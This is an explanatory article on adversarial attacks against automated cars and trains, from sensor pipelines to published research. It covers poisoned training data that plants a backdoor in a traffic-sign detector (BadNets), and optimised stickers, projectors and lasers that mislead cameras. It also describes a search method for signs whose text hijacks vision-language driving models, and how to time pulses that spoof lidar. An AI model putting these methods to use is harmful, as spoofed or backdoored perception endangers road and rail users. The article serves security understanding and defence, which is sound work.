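# Adversarial attacks on AI-enabled cars and railways: false sensor signals, false traffic data and the standards against them

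## How do cars and trains turn signals into decisions?

Automated cars and trains steer, accelerate and brake according to what their sensors measure and what they receive by radio or cable. An adversarial attack deliberately falsifies those inputs. The attacker may stick a pattern on a road sign, send false laser or satellite signals, or transmit a forged command. The vehicle's software then acts on false information, even though it is working as its makers intended. Some of these attacks exploit machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Others would work just as well on a vehicle without machine learning, and telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of how the vehicles work.

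### One car at a junction

A car approaching a stop sign behind a cyclist relies on several sensors. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on car perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes what each one adds. The camera gives a flat image with colour and lettering, so the car uses it to read the sign. Cameras are cheap and sharp but do poorly in low light. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which the software gets the cyclist's distance and shape. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and direction, and gets speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It keeps working in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture. GNSS, the family of satellite positioning systems that includes GPS and Galileo, supplies the car's absolute position. An inertial measurement unit records acceleration and orientation, which the car uses to keep track of its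 position when satellite signals drop out.

Perception is the part of the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signs, mainly using neural networks. One network draws boxes around objects in the camera image and gives each box a label ("stop sign", "cyclist") and a confidence score. Another draws three-dimensional boxes around clusters of lidar points. Many designs then combine the sensors' data into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion.

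Localisation estimates the car's position, often to within centimetres. It commonly uses a Kalman filter, a formula that predicts the car's new position from its last position and measured motion. The filter then combines this prediction with a new measurement, such as a satellite fix, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. Unlike a neural network, the filter isn't trained on examples, but false measurements can cause errors in both.

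Tracking links the cyclist's box in one frame to the box in the next to build up a path and a speed. Prediction extends that path into the near future. Planning chooses a route and a trajectory, in this case slowing behind the cyclist and stopping at the line. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the chain in roughly this order in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, while Khan and colleagues file localisation and prediction under planning. Khan and colleagues also point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. If perception reports a speed-limit sign where the stop sign stands, even a faultless planner will plan to drive on, unless a map or another source contradicts the report.

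Zhang and colleagues exclude "end-to-end" designs, in which a trained network covers much or all of the path from sensor data to driving action. Findings about how an error passes from one module to the next may not apply to those cars, and more of each system is open to attacks on machine learning.

How much a false input matters also depends on whether a person is driving. The industry's usual scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the scale, mainly distinguishes the levels by whether the person in the driver's seat is driving. Someone using driver support features is driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Someone using automated driving features is not driving, even behind the wheel. The division falls between Levels 2 and 3, because under SAE International's *Taxonomy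 and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. In a Level 2 car, an attentive driver can notice that the car is running a stop sign and brake. A driverless taxi has no driver on board to do this, so the system must already include a way to catch the error.

### One train on a main line

A train cannot steer and often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. Railways therefore controlled trains from outside the cab long before they had computers, and that control still mostly follows fixed rules.

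Railway signalling is based on the interlocking, which permits only routes that do not conflict. It needs data on which sections of track are occupied, and one long-established source is the track circuit. Equipment at one end of a section feeds a current through the rails to hold a relay closed at the other end. When a train enters, its axles connect the rails, the relay loses its current and opens, and the section shows as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut also opens the relay, so the circuit is fail-safe, meaning that a detected fault leads to a safe state, which on a railway is usually a stopped train.

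Automatic train protection sits above the interlocking and enforces speed limits and the movement authority, which is permission to proceed up to a stated point. Europe's standard system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026) explains how a train receives its authority at ETCS Levels 1 and 2, which are unrelated to the levels for cars. At Level 1, much of the data comes from balises, transponders between the rails that send a message to each train passing over them. At Level 2, a trackside computer called the radio block centre sends authorities continuously by radio, and the balises mainly tell the train where it is. The radio link today is GSM-R, a railway version of an old mobile phone standard, and a 5G-based successor, FRMCS, is coming.

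Between balises, the onboard computer uses odometry to estimate the train's position from the distance travelled since the last balise. It uses satellite signals only as a clock. If the train does not detect an expected balise, it makes an emergency stop, although engineers can suppress this response near known sources of interference. The trackside system can extend a movement authority but cannot simply withdraw it, and can shorten it only with the train's cooperation. There are separate messages for emergency stops.

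Automatic train operation drives the train. Its onboard unit receives descriptions of the track and the timetable and calculates three speeds: one that keeps to the timetable, one that respects the limits ETCS supervises, and one that stops the train at the right spot on the platform. It then uses the lowest of the three. These calculations are arithmetic and involve no machine learning. The unit controls both traction and brakes. ETCS controls only the brakes, but it can override automatic driving by applying them. Automatic train supervision, the top layer, regulates traffic across the line.

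How far these layers replace people varies. A five-step scale, the Grades of Automation (GoA), describes the division of labour, here as Athar, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems*, set it out:

| Grade | Safe route and speed | Driving | Watching the track | Doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | People | Driver | Driver | People |
| GoA 1 | System | Driver | Driver | People |
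| GoA 2 | System | System | Driver | People |
| GoA 3 | System | System | System | Staff on board |
| GoA 4 | System | System | System | System |

The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 is the one that can bring machine learning close to a safety decision, because something other than a driver must notice a person or a fallen tree on the line. Athar and colleagues find growing use of machine vision, condition monitoring and data-driven maintenance elsewhere on the railway, but these functions inspect the railway and do not authorise movement. Even the older layers are unevenly deployed. Darowski and colleagues report full deployment of the European system in Belgium and Luxembourg and less than 1% in Germany. The United States has its own system, Positive Train Control, which has operated since the end of 2020 on every route mile where federal rules require it.

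### Kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual example is a stop sign with a sticker computed to cause such an error. The weakness is in what the model learned, even though the camera works correctly.

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor a false physical signal that it accepts as a real measurement, such as a laser pulse timed to look like an echo from an object that is not there. False data injection means inserting false messages or values into the data a system receives from others, such as an invented traffic jam in a navigation feed. Both can work against systems that don't use machine learning. Athar and colleagues note that if an attacker corrupts a railway's field equipment, an automated function may execute correct logic on untrustworthy inputs. Attackers can also combine spoofing with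 an attack on a machine-learning model, for example by spoofing lidar points in a pattern chosen to fool the neural network that interprets them.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates poisoning at the training stage from "evasion" at the deployment stage, its term for attacks that use adversarial examples. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity.

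Attacks on perception tend to have one of two effects, whatever the method. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that does not exist.

### How an attacker computes an adversarial example

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, written θ, so as to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is on an input x whose true label is y. The attacker leaves θ alone and searches over the input instead. In notation close to that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the problem is to find the change d that achieves

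max L(θ, x + d, y), over all d in S,

where S is the set of allowed changes, for instance "no pixel may move by more than ε". An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, say "speed limit", minimises the loss on that label instead. For a sticker, S has a different shape: the attacker may change one patch of the sign a great deal and the rest not at all, and the result has to work at many distances and angles and in different light.

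*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a dot product to explain why a small d can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. The total increase is ε times m times n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. It therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

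In a made-up example with 150,000 pixel values, weights all of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the chosen change shifts the score by 10.5. Random noise of the same size, with each pixel value equally likely to go up or down, mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each pixel and, in a single step, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The changes were visible, but a person could still read the digits. On a large image-recognition network, changing pixels by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label of a photograph.

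Stronger attacks take many small steps and pull the result back into S after each one. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five small test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests, but does not prove, that the method gets close to the worst case.

### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. NIST notes that researchers study this very strong assumption mainly to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a modest number for an online image service, but a carmaker offers no query service for its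 sign recogniser, so an attacker could need many hours with a vehicle of the same model.

A transfer attack avoids most of the querying. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, but it works less well than a direct attack. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, examples computed directly on an ordinary network fooled it 89.4% of the time. Examples computed on a different network, trained to resist such attacks, fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time. A success rate from a white-box test is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker without access to the model could do to a car on the road, and the two kinds of success rate should not be averaged together.

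### BadNets: a fault that waits for a sticker

An attacker who can access a model's training process can install a weakness instead of searching for one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this with a traffic-sign detector. They took a public set of 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning) and pasted a small square or a picture of a bomb or flower onto copies of some signs. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits and trained the detector on the mixture. This creates a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until the trigger (here, the pasted square or picture) appears.

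All three versions classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. On clean images, the version with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a normally trained detector, so a buyer who tested only average accuracy would have accepted it. A buyer who also checked each type of sign might have questioned the bomb version, which scored 76.3% on speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the normal detector. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

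The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After the researchers adapted the random-error version of the US model to Swedish signs using clean data, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

The outdoor test used only one photograph, and the experiment made the strong assumption that an attacker has complete control of the training. The detector is also nine years old. The experiment showed that ordinary accuracy testing can miss a backdoor, but it did not estimate how likely anyone is to plant one in a production car.

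### Random faults and chosen ones

Cars and trains must meet demanding safety requirements, but the way engineers calculate the safety figures may not account for deliberately false signals. Functional safety, the discipline behind the international standard IEC 61508, deals with hazards that arise from failures, design defects and human error. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an intentional and adaptive adversary is not among the discipline's typical sources of risk.

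If two sensors each give a dangerously wrong reading once in 10,000 hours and their faults are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, so a designer can reasonably rely on the pair. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) describes an airbag designed on this principle, in which a voter checks the crash sensor against a gyroscope before the airbag fires. An attacker who can falsify both readings will falsify them together, so the calculation no longer applies. Thomas (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle*, concluded more generally that the assumption of independence fails under any credible threat of attack, because an attacker might be able to create any pattern of unlikely events.

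Not every safety engineer accepts that the gap is so wide. Johnson (2016), in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, quoted to a mailing list a message from Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell. Driscoll argued that at very low permitted failure rates "Murphy is indistinguishable from Satan", meaning that a system built to survive almost anything nature can produce will also survive most of what a person can do to it. He made an exception for coordinated attacks against independent components.

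This argument is partly right. It fits the track circuit well, where a cut wire has the same effect whether a storm or a saboteur cut it. But the exception matters a great deal for a car that relies on several sensors checking each other. Adversarial examples seem to be a second exception. In the made-up calculation above, the chosen change shifts the score nearly 400 times as far as typical noise does, and random noise would produce even a tenth of that shift too rarely for any amount of road testing to find it. Tests that sample conditions as they occur can therefore show a very low failure rate and still miss inputs that an attacker finds in minutes.

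According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), all engineering guarantees hold only if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, and security differs from safety because the environment actively tries to break them. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) adds that a company's safety and security staff also often work in physically separate places.

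Fail-safe design helps against some attacks, but others exploit it. Athar and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of an attack on a railway. In one, the attacker creates an unsafe state that looks valid, such as a false position that passes every check. In the other, the attack triggers the fail-safe response. Each train stops as it should and nobody is hurt, but if enough trains stop at once, the attack shuts down the railway.

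## How can a car's cameras be misled?

A camera records whatever light reaches it, so an attacker can mislead one without touching the car, perhaps with just a printed pattern, a lamp or a sign with words on it. But the attacker loses control over individual pixels. A stop sign that covers a few dozen pixels at a distance covers thousands a few seconds later, at a different angle and perhaps in shadow. Early adversarial examples, which researchers tuned to a single image, often stopped working after small changes of this kind. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded that physical attacks were not feasible and posed no real threat.

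### Printed patterns that work from many angles

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around the problem by changing what the attacker optimises. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for one pattern that works on average across a whole range of viewing conditions. The attacker first chooses a set T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance, shifts in brightness and camera noise. The attacker then looks for the altered image x′ that achieves

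max E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ dist(t(x′), t(x)) ], over random t from T.

Here P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y* for the transformed image, and E is the average over the transformations. The second term measures how different the altered image looks from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attacker. The program can't compute the averages exactly, so at each step it draws a batch of random views and calculates how changing each part of the pattern would affect the result in each view. It then adjusts the pattern in the direction that helps most across the batch, so details that help from only one angle tend to cancel out.

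Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images to make the classifier give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, it gave that label in 96.4% of transformed views. For solid objects, they treated the computer-graphics step that draws an object from a given viewpoint as one more transformation. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball with "espresso" as its target received that label in 59 out of 100 photographs.

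The wider the range of conditions in which a pattern must work, the larger the change has to be. This is one reason attacks on road signs use visible blotches instead of the near-invisible noise of the earlier digital experiments.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, worked on real stop signs at about the same time. In the notation of the earlier attack formula, with L as the loss and d as the change to the image, they looked for the pattern that achieves

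min λ‖M·d‖ + N + E[ L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d), y*) ].

M is a mask that confines the change to certain patches of the sign. N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The xᵢ are pictures of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ shifts and tilts the pattern to match the sign's position in each picture. Athalye and colleagues had simulated all their views, but Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with photographs taken at various distances and angles, because they suspected simulation alone would miss some physical effects. They also shaped the mask to resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

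Their black and white stickers caused a classifier of US signs to label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 stationary test positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera fixed to the car, starting about 250 feet away. They tested every tenth frame of the video, and the classifier gave the speed-limit label in 84.8% of those frames. It labelled the same sign correctly every time when the stickers were absent. A second classifier, which they had trained mainly on German signs, gave the attacker's intended label from 80% of the stationary positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

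These results became the standard illustration of the danger to automated cars, but the experiment was much easier for the attacker than a real road. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew their internals. Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly: from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. A person had also cropped every image, so the software only had to classify the sign, not find it. With looser, partly random cropping, one classifier gave the intended wrong label to about 70% of images and the other to about 60%, although both still mislabeled at least 90%.

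A car has to use a detector to find the sign in the whole scene first. This made the attack harder but did not rule it out. Eykholt and colleagues cite 2017 experiments by Lu and others in which physical adversarial signs failed against detectors, but they also report that an improved version of their own method later succeeded against one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how other researchers extended expectation over transformation to detectors by also averaging over the image regions that a detector proposes as possible objects.

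Recent attacks use an image generator to produce much of the image. Patterns that an attacker optimises pixel by pixel tend to fit the quirks of one model, so they often fail on another, and they look odd to passers-by. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a system that instead uses a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. DiffSign steers the generator with a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, to produce an image that recognition software classifies as a genuine traffic sign but a person sees as something harmless. Its average success rate in physical tests was 83.3%, over a range of distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types. This is an appearing attack, which makes software detect a sign where there is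 none. The stop-sign stickers changed the label of a real sign, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

DiffSign's larger advance is probably that its patterns carry over from one model to another, since an attacker on a real road will seldom know which model a passing car uses. The rest of the car's software determines whether it then acts on the false sign. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) have tested stickers against the sign recognition in cars on sale.

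### Marks on the road

Lane markings have no lettering and hardly any distinctive shape. Lane-keeping software has to accept lines that are worn, broken or half covered, so it can also accept false ones. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab, a group that looks for security flaws in cars and other products, placed a few small stickers on the road surface at an intersection. Tesla's Autopilot treated them as the continuation of a lane line and steered the test car towards the oncoming lane. A driver might notice such plain marks without seeing any reason for alarm.

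Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, computed a road patch whose pattern looks like dirt. This is harder than computing a sticker for a sign, because the car's reaction to the patch changes what the camera sees next. Once the car drifts left, for example, the patch appears further to the right. They therefore included the car's motion in the optimisation. They tested the patch on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars, using 80 scenarios from recorded drives. It succeeded in more than 97% of them, in less than a second on average, which is faster than a typical driver reacts. Most of these results come from recordings and simulation, so they are better evidence of how the software steers than of how the patch would perform in real traffic and weather.

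A shadow can also mislead lane detection, because the edge between sunlit and shaded asphalt is a line of contrast. The shadow leaves no trace for an investigator to find. MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, searched for shadow shapes that mislead lane detection without using the model's internals.

### Projectors, flickering lamps and infrared

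Attackers can use projectors as well as shadows to mislead a car's cameras. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla on Autopilot, and the car braked. They also projected a road sign, which caused a Mobileye driver-assistance unit to display a false notification. In another test, they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, too short for most drivers to notice but long enough for a camera to capture.

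Unlike stickers, phantoms require no computation by the attacker, and the recognition software is right that the picture shows a pedestrian. The error is treating a flat picture as a solid object. Training the software to resist adversarial examples would therefore do little against phantoms. A second measurement, such as distance, would help more, because it could show that a projected pedestrian lies flat on the asphalt.

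Other attacks exploit the rolling shutter found in many camera chips, which records an image row by row. If a lamp changes colour very quickly, a person sees steady light, but different rows of the image capture different colours, so stripes appear across whatever the lamp illuminates. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, use light-emitting diodes to put stripes across a traffic sign in the camera's image. They choose the stripes so that the software misreads the sign, which still looks normal to the driver.

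The camera's shutter creates the stripes, and their arrangement exploits what the machine-learning model has learned. Defenders can intervene at either stage. A chip that exposes all its rows at once would not produce the stripes. For cars with existing cameras, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, proposes software that looks for stripes and restores the sign's natural appearance. The paper reports that this significantly reduces the effect of the attack.

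Attacks with infrared light don't require such timing. Camera chips respond to wavelengths just beyond what people can see, and a camera without an infrared filter records them as part of the picture. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs and caused misreadings in at least 80.5% of cases outdoors with a moving vehicle. A filter would block most of this light, but a camera designed to work well at night may not have one.

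Thermal cameras, which form an image from heat, are not a simple solution either. Researchers at the University of Florida found ways to trick them and alerted some manufacturers, according to heise's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*.

All these attacks require equipment near the road, and they depend more on conditions than a sticker does. A projected image has to be bright enough to show up in daylight, and a laser has to stay on target. In their review of 48 studies, Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and a bias towards short evaluations among the main gaps in the research. A short test can show that an attack is possible, but it gives much less idea of how often the attack would work in ordinary evening traffic.

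### How stripes mislead a pair of cameras

Some cars and many robots use two cameras side by side to measure distance, much as people use two eyes. The software picks a point in the left image, such as the corner of a number plate, and looks for the same point along the same row of the right image. The sideways shift between the two positions is the disparity, D. A near object shifts a lot and a far one only slightly, so the distance is

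Z = f·B / D,

where B is the separation of the cameras and f is the focal length in pixels. Everything depends on finding the right match. The software assigns each possible shift a cost, which is low when the two patches of image look alike, and generally chooses the shift with the lowest cost.

Repeated patterns undermine that choice. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, each stripe looks the same as its neighbours, and a match that is one stripe off looks as good as the correct one. *DepthVanish* (2025) puts this as

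C(x, D) ≈ C(x, D + n·s) for every whole number n,

where C is the cost of matching point x at shift D. The image data alone no longer determine the distance.

A made-up example gives an idea of how large the error can be. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and a car 15 metres ahead has a flat pattern on its back that repeats every w = 0.15 metres. The correct shift is f·B/Z pixels, and one repeat takes up f·w/Z pixels. If the software matches n repeats too far along, it calculates a distance of

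Z·B / (B + n·w).

A shift of one repeat puts the car at 10 or 30 metres, depending on the direction of the shift. In this idealised case the focal length cancels out, so the proportional error depends only on the ratio of the pattern's spacing to the distance between the cameras. The car behind will probably brake needlessly if the car ahead appears too close, and may brake too late if it appears too far away.

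Researchers at the University of Florida and two universities in Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a driving test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement does not give the error in metres, so the 10 and 30 metres above illustrate the geometry and are not measurements from the test. The team is due to present the full study at the ACM's computer security conference in November.

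Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, stresses that the stripe problem can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can also cause it. Most adversarial examples, by contrast, would almost never arise by chance. Ordinary road testing might therefore reveal the stripe problem, and a carmaker would have reason to fix it even if nobody ever attacked a car this way.

It is less clear how easily an attacker can exploit this. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres, and the system estimated its distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, to form a grid, made the patch much more effective. The simple pattern may have failed because the patch's outer edges have only one correct match, and a neural network that takes in a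 wide area can use them to match the ambiguous middle. The two groups also tested different systems, and a pattern that fools a simple matching algorithm may not fool a trained network.

An attacker may not need much computation in either case. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes patches built from three visual features that had proved effective in earlier tests: many holes, repeated blocks and sharp detail. The researchers compared these with a conventionally optimised patch in physical trials, using cameras 0.3 metres apart and as high as those on a typical SUV. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead computed a texture for the entire surface of a car, optimised so that the car merges with its background in the estimated depth. The attack hides the car from distance estimation, not from recognition. Because the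 texture covers the whole car, it can work from several viewpoints, which a flat patch cannot easily do.

Light can also create false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that uses two projectors to produce glare in both cameras. The software matches the glare from one projector in the left image with the glare from the other in the right image and treats them as one object. In one test, this created a false object close to the cameras when the projectors were 9 metres away. A different arrangement made the false depth too large, which hid the distance of a real obstacle.

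The Florida researchers addressed the cause of the stripe problem rather than just training models on more striped pictures. They changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns, which prevents the software from choosing a wrong depth. They also altered the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested both defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. The approach seems sound, but where a pattern really is ambiguous, a car that must know the distance will need another way to measure it.

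### Signs that work as instructions

Some experimental driving systems send camera images to a large vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text and answers in text. The system turns the answer into a driving action. Such a model can help in situations that its designers didn't foresee, partly because it can read. But anyone can hold up a sign, and the model may follow the words on it as if they were an instruction. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands inside material that a language model is only supposed to examine.

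*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a systematic way to find signs that mislead driving systems. Just writing a command on a sign was unreliable. When DriveLM, a research system that applies a vision-language model to driving, was shown signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed", its decision was still to stop for pedestrians. Changing the colours of the "Proceed" sign changed that decision.

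Their attack is black-box, although the researchers do assume that the attacker knows the standing instructions the system gives the model. The goal is a sign π, meaning a choice of words and appearance, that achieves

max Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ* ].

Iᵢ is one of several images of the scene, g adds the sign to it, p is the system's own prompt and f is the model's answer. The expression in brackets equals 1 when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker uses the formula to find one sign whose words work in many views, just as expectation over transformation is used to find a sticker that does.

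The number of possible phrases is enormous, so the search has two stages. First, a second language model proposes short commands one at a time. The program tests each one on the target and feeds the result back to the model before generating the next, until it has a short list. In the second stage, the program tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best and draws the next round from similar combinations. The method can also vary a sign's font, size and position, but Burbano and colleagues varied only the wording and colours in their experiments to limit the number of queries.

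They tested the attack on two general-purpose models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. With GPT-4o, DriveLM gave the answer the attacker wanted in 81.8% of cases, and with InternVL in 54.7%. The researchers added these signs digitally to recorded street scenes. On scenes that they had not used in the search, the figures need to be read next to the error rates without any sign:

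| Model in DriveLM | Attacker's answer, no sign | Attacker's answer, with sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL gave the unsafe answer in a third of cases without any attack, so the sign accounts for a much smaller share of its unsafe answers. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's stronger transfer to GPT-4o to that model's better text recognition. If they are right, better text recognition won't protect a driving model by itself and may make it easier to command.

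The wording of the sign mattered more than its colours, but optimising both worked best. In tests with GPT-4o where the aim was to make the car proceed, a random phrase from the list in optimised colours succeeded 58.3% of the time. An optimised phrase in plain colours succeeded 66.2% of the time, and optimising both raised the figure to 84.2%. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of English and Spanish ("Turn izquierda") also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read.

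In a separate test, a simulated drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, and the attack worked more often from new camera views when the sign had been tuned to several views instead of one. A sign tuned to a single view succeeded 84.4% of the time in that view but only 48.4% in new ones. A sign tuned to several views succeeded 72.8% of the time on the images used to tune it and about 71% on new ones.

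Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and tried them on a miniature robot car with a front camera. They placed a second robot directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop. With no sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the second robot and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1% respectively. These percentages come from photographs the researchers took with the robot's camera in varied positions and lighting, so they measure wrong commands, not collisions. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, then cited the words on the sign as evidence that it was safe to do so.

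As the Italian motoring magazine MotorBox points out in *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, the tests used general-purpose models, not the proprietary and often more specialised vision systems in cars on sale. The percentages also come from two models that have since had successors. The underlying weakness seems likely to last, because it comes from having one model both read the scene and choose the action.

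Burbano and colleagues suggest three defences, none of which they tested. Filters could look for commands in the image or in the model's output. Further training could make models less likely to follow text in a scene. Methods that give mathematical guarantees against altered patches of an image might extend to signs. They also explain why two obvious remedies fall short. Verifying who issued a command works in a household with a few known speakers, but not for signs on a public street. Ignoring all text would stop the attack, but the car could not follow a road worker holding up a handwritten sign.

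The researchers conclude that the system has to check whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical surroundings. That is demanding, given that DriveLM identified the pedestrians and still selected a turn towards them. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out entirely, because language models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

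## How can lidar and radar be misled?

Unlike cameras, which only receive light, lidar and radar send out a signal and measure its echo. A signal from another source can mislead them if it resembles that echo.

### Distance from the timing of a pulse

A typical lidar fires a short laser pulse and measures the time t until a reflection returns. The distance to the object is

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. A pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after emission gives 300,000,000 × 0.0000002 / 2, or 30 metres. Each nanosecond is worth 15 centimetres.

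The lidar does the same calculation for a false pulse. If the road is empty and an attacker's pulse arrives after 200 nanoseconds, a point appears 30 metres ahead. In an appearing attack, enough of these points form a false object. In a hiding attack, the false pulses overpower real reflections. If the lidar accepts the false pulse instead of the reflection from a pedestrian 20 metres away, the pedestrian's point moves to 30 metres. Once the attacker has displaced most of the pedestrian's points, the software has few left to recognise the pedestrian by.

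The hard part of spoofing a lidar is timing the false pulses. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes the first lidar spoofing attack, from 2015, which caught the lidar's pulses and sent them back. A relay of this kind can't create an object closer than the attacker's equipment. Suppose the equipment is 40 metres away. The lidar's pulse takes 133 nanoseconds to get there and the reply takes another 133, so the lidar measures 40 metres even if the reply is instant. To create an object at 30 metres, the attacker has to fire 67 nanoseconds after the lidar does, before the lidar's pulse has arrived.

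The attacker therefore has to predict when the lidar will fire. Older lidars scan in a fixed rhythm, which the attacker can detect with a light sensor. Researchers first used this method, called synchronised spoofing, in 2017, but could place only about 10 false points.

### Making do with too few points

According to Sato and colleagues, an attacker must inject about 2,000 false points across 15 degrees of the lidar's view to fake a convincing car just ahead. In 2019 Cao and colleagues could inject only about 60, so they also attacked the neural network that interprets the points. Their method, Adv-LiDAR, searched for an adversarial example, in this case an arrangement of a few spoofed points that the network would report as an obstacle. The method required knowledge of the network's internals.

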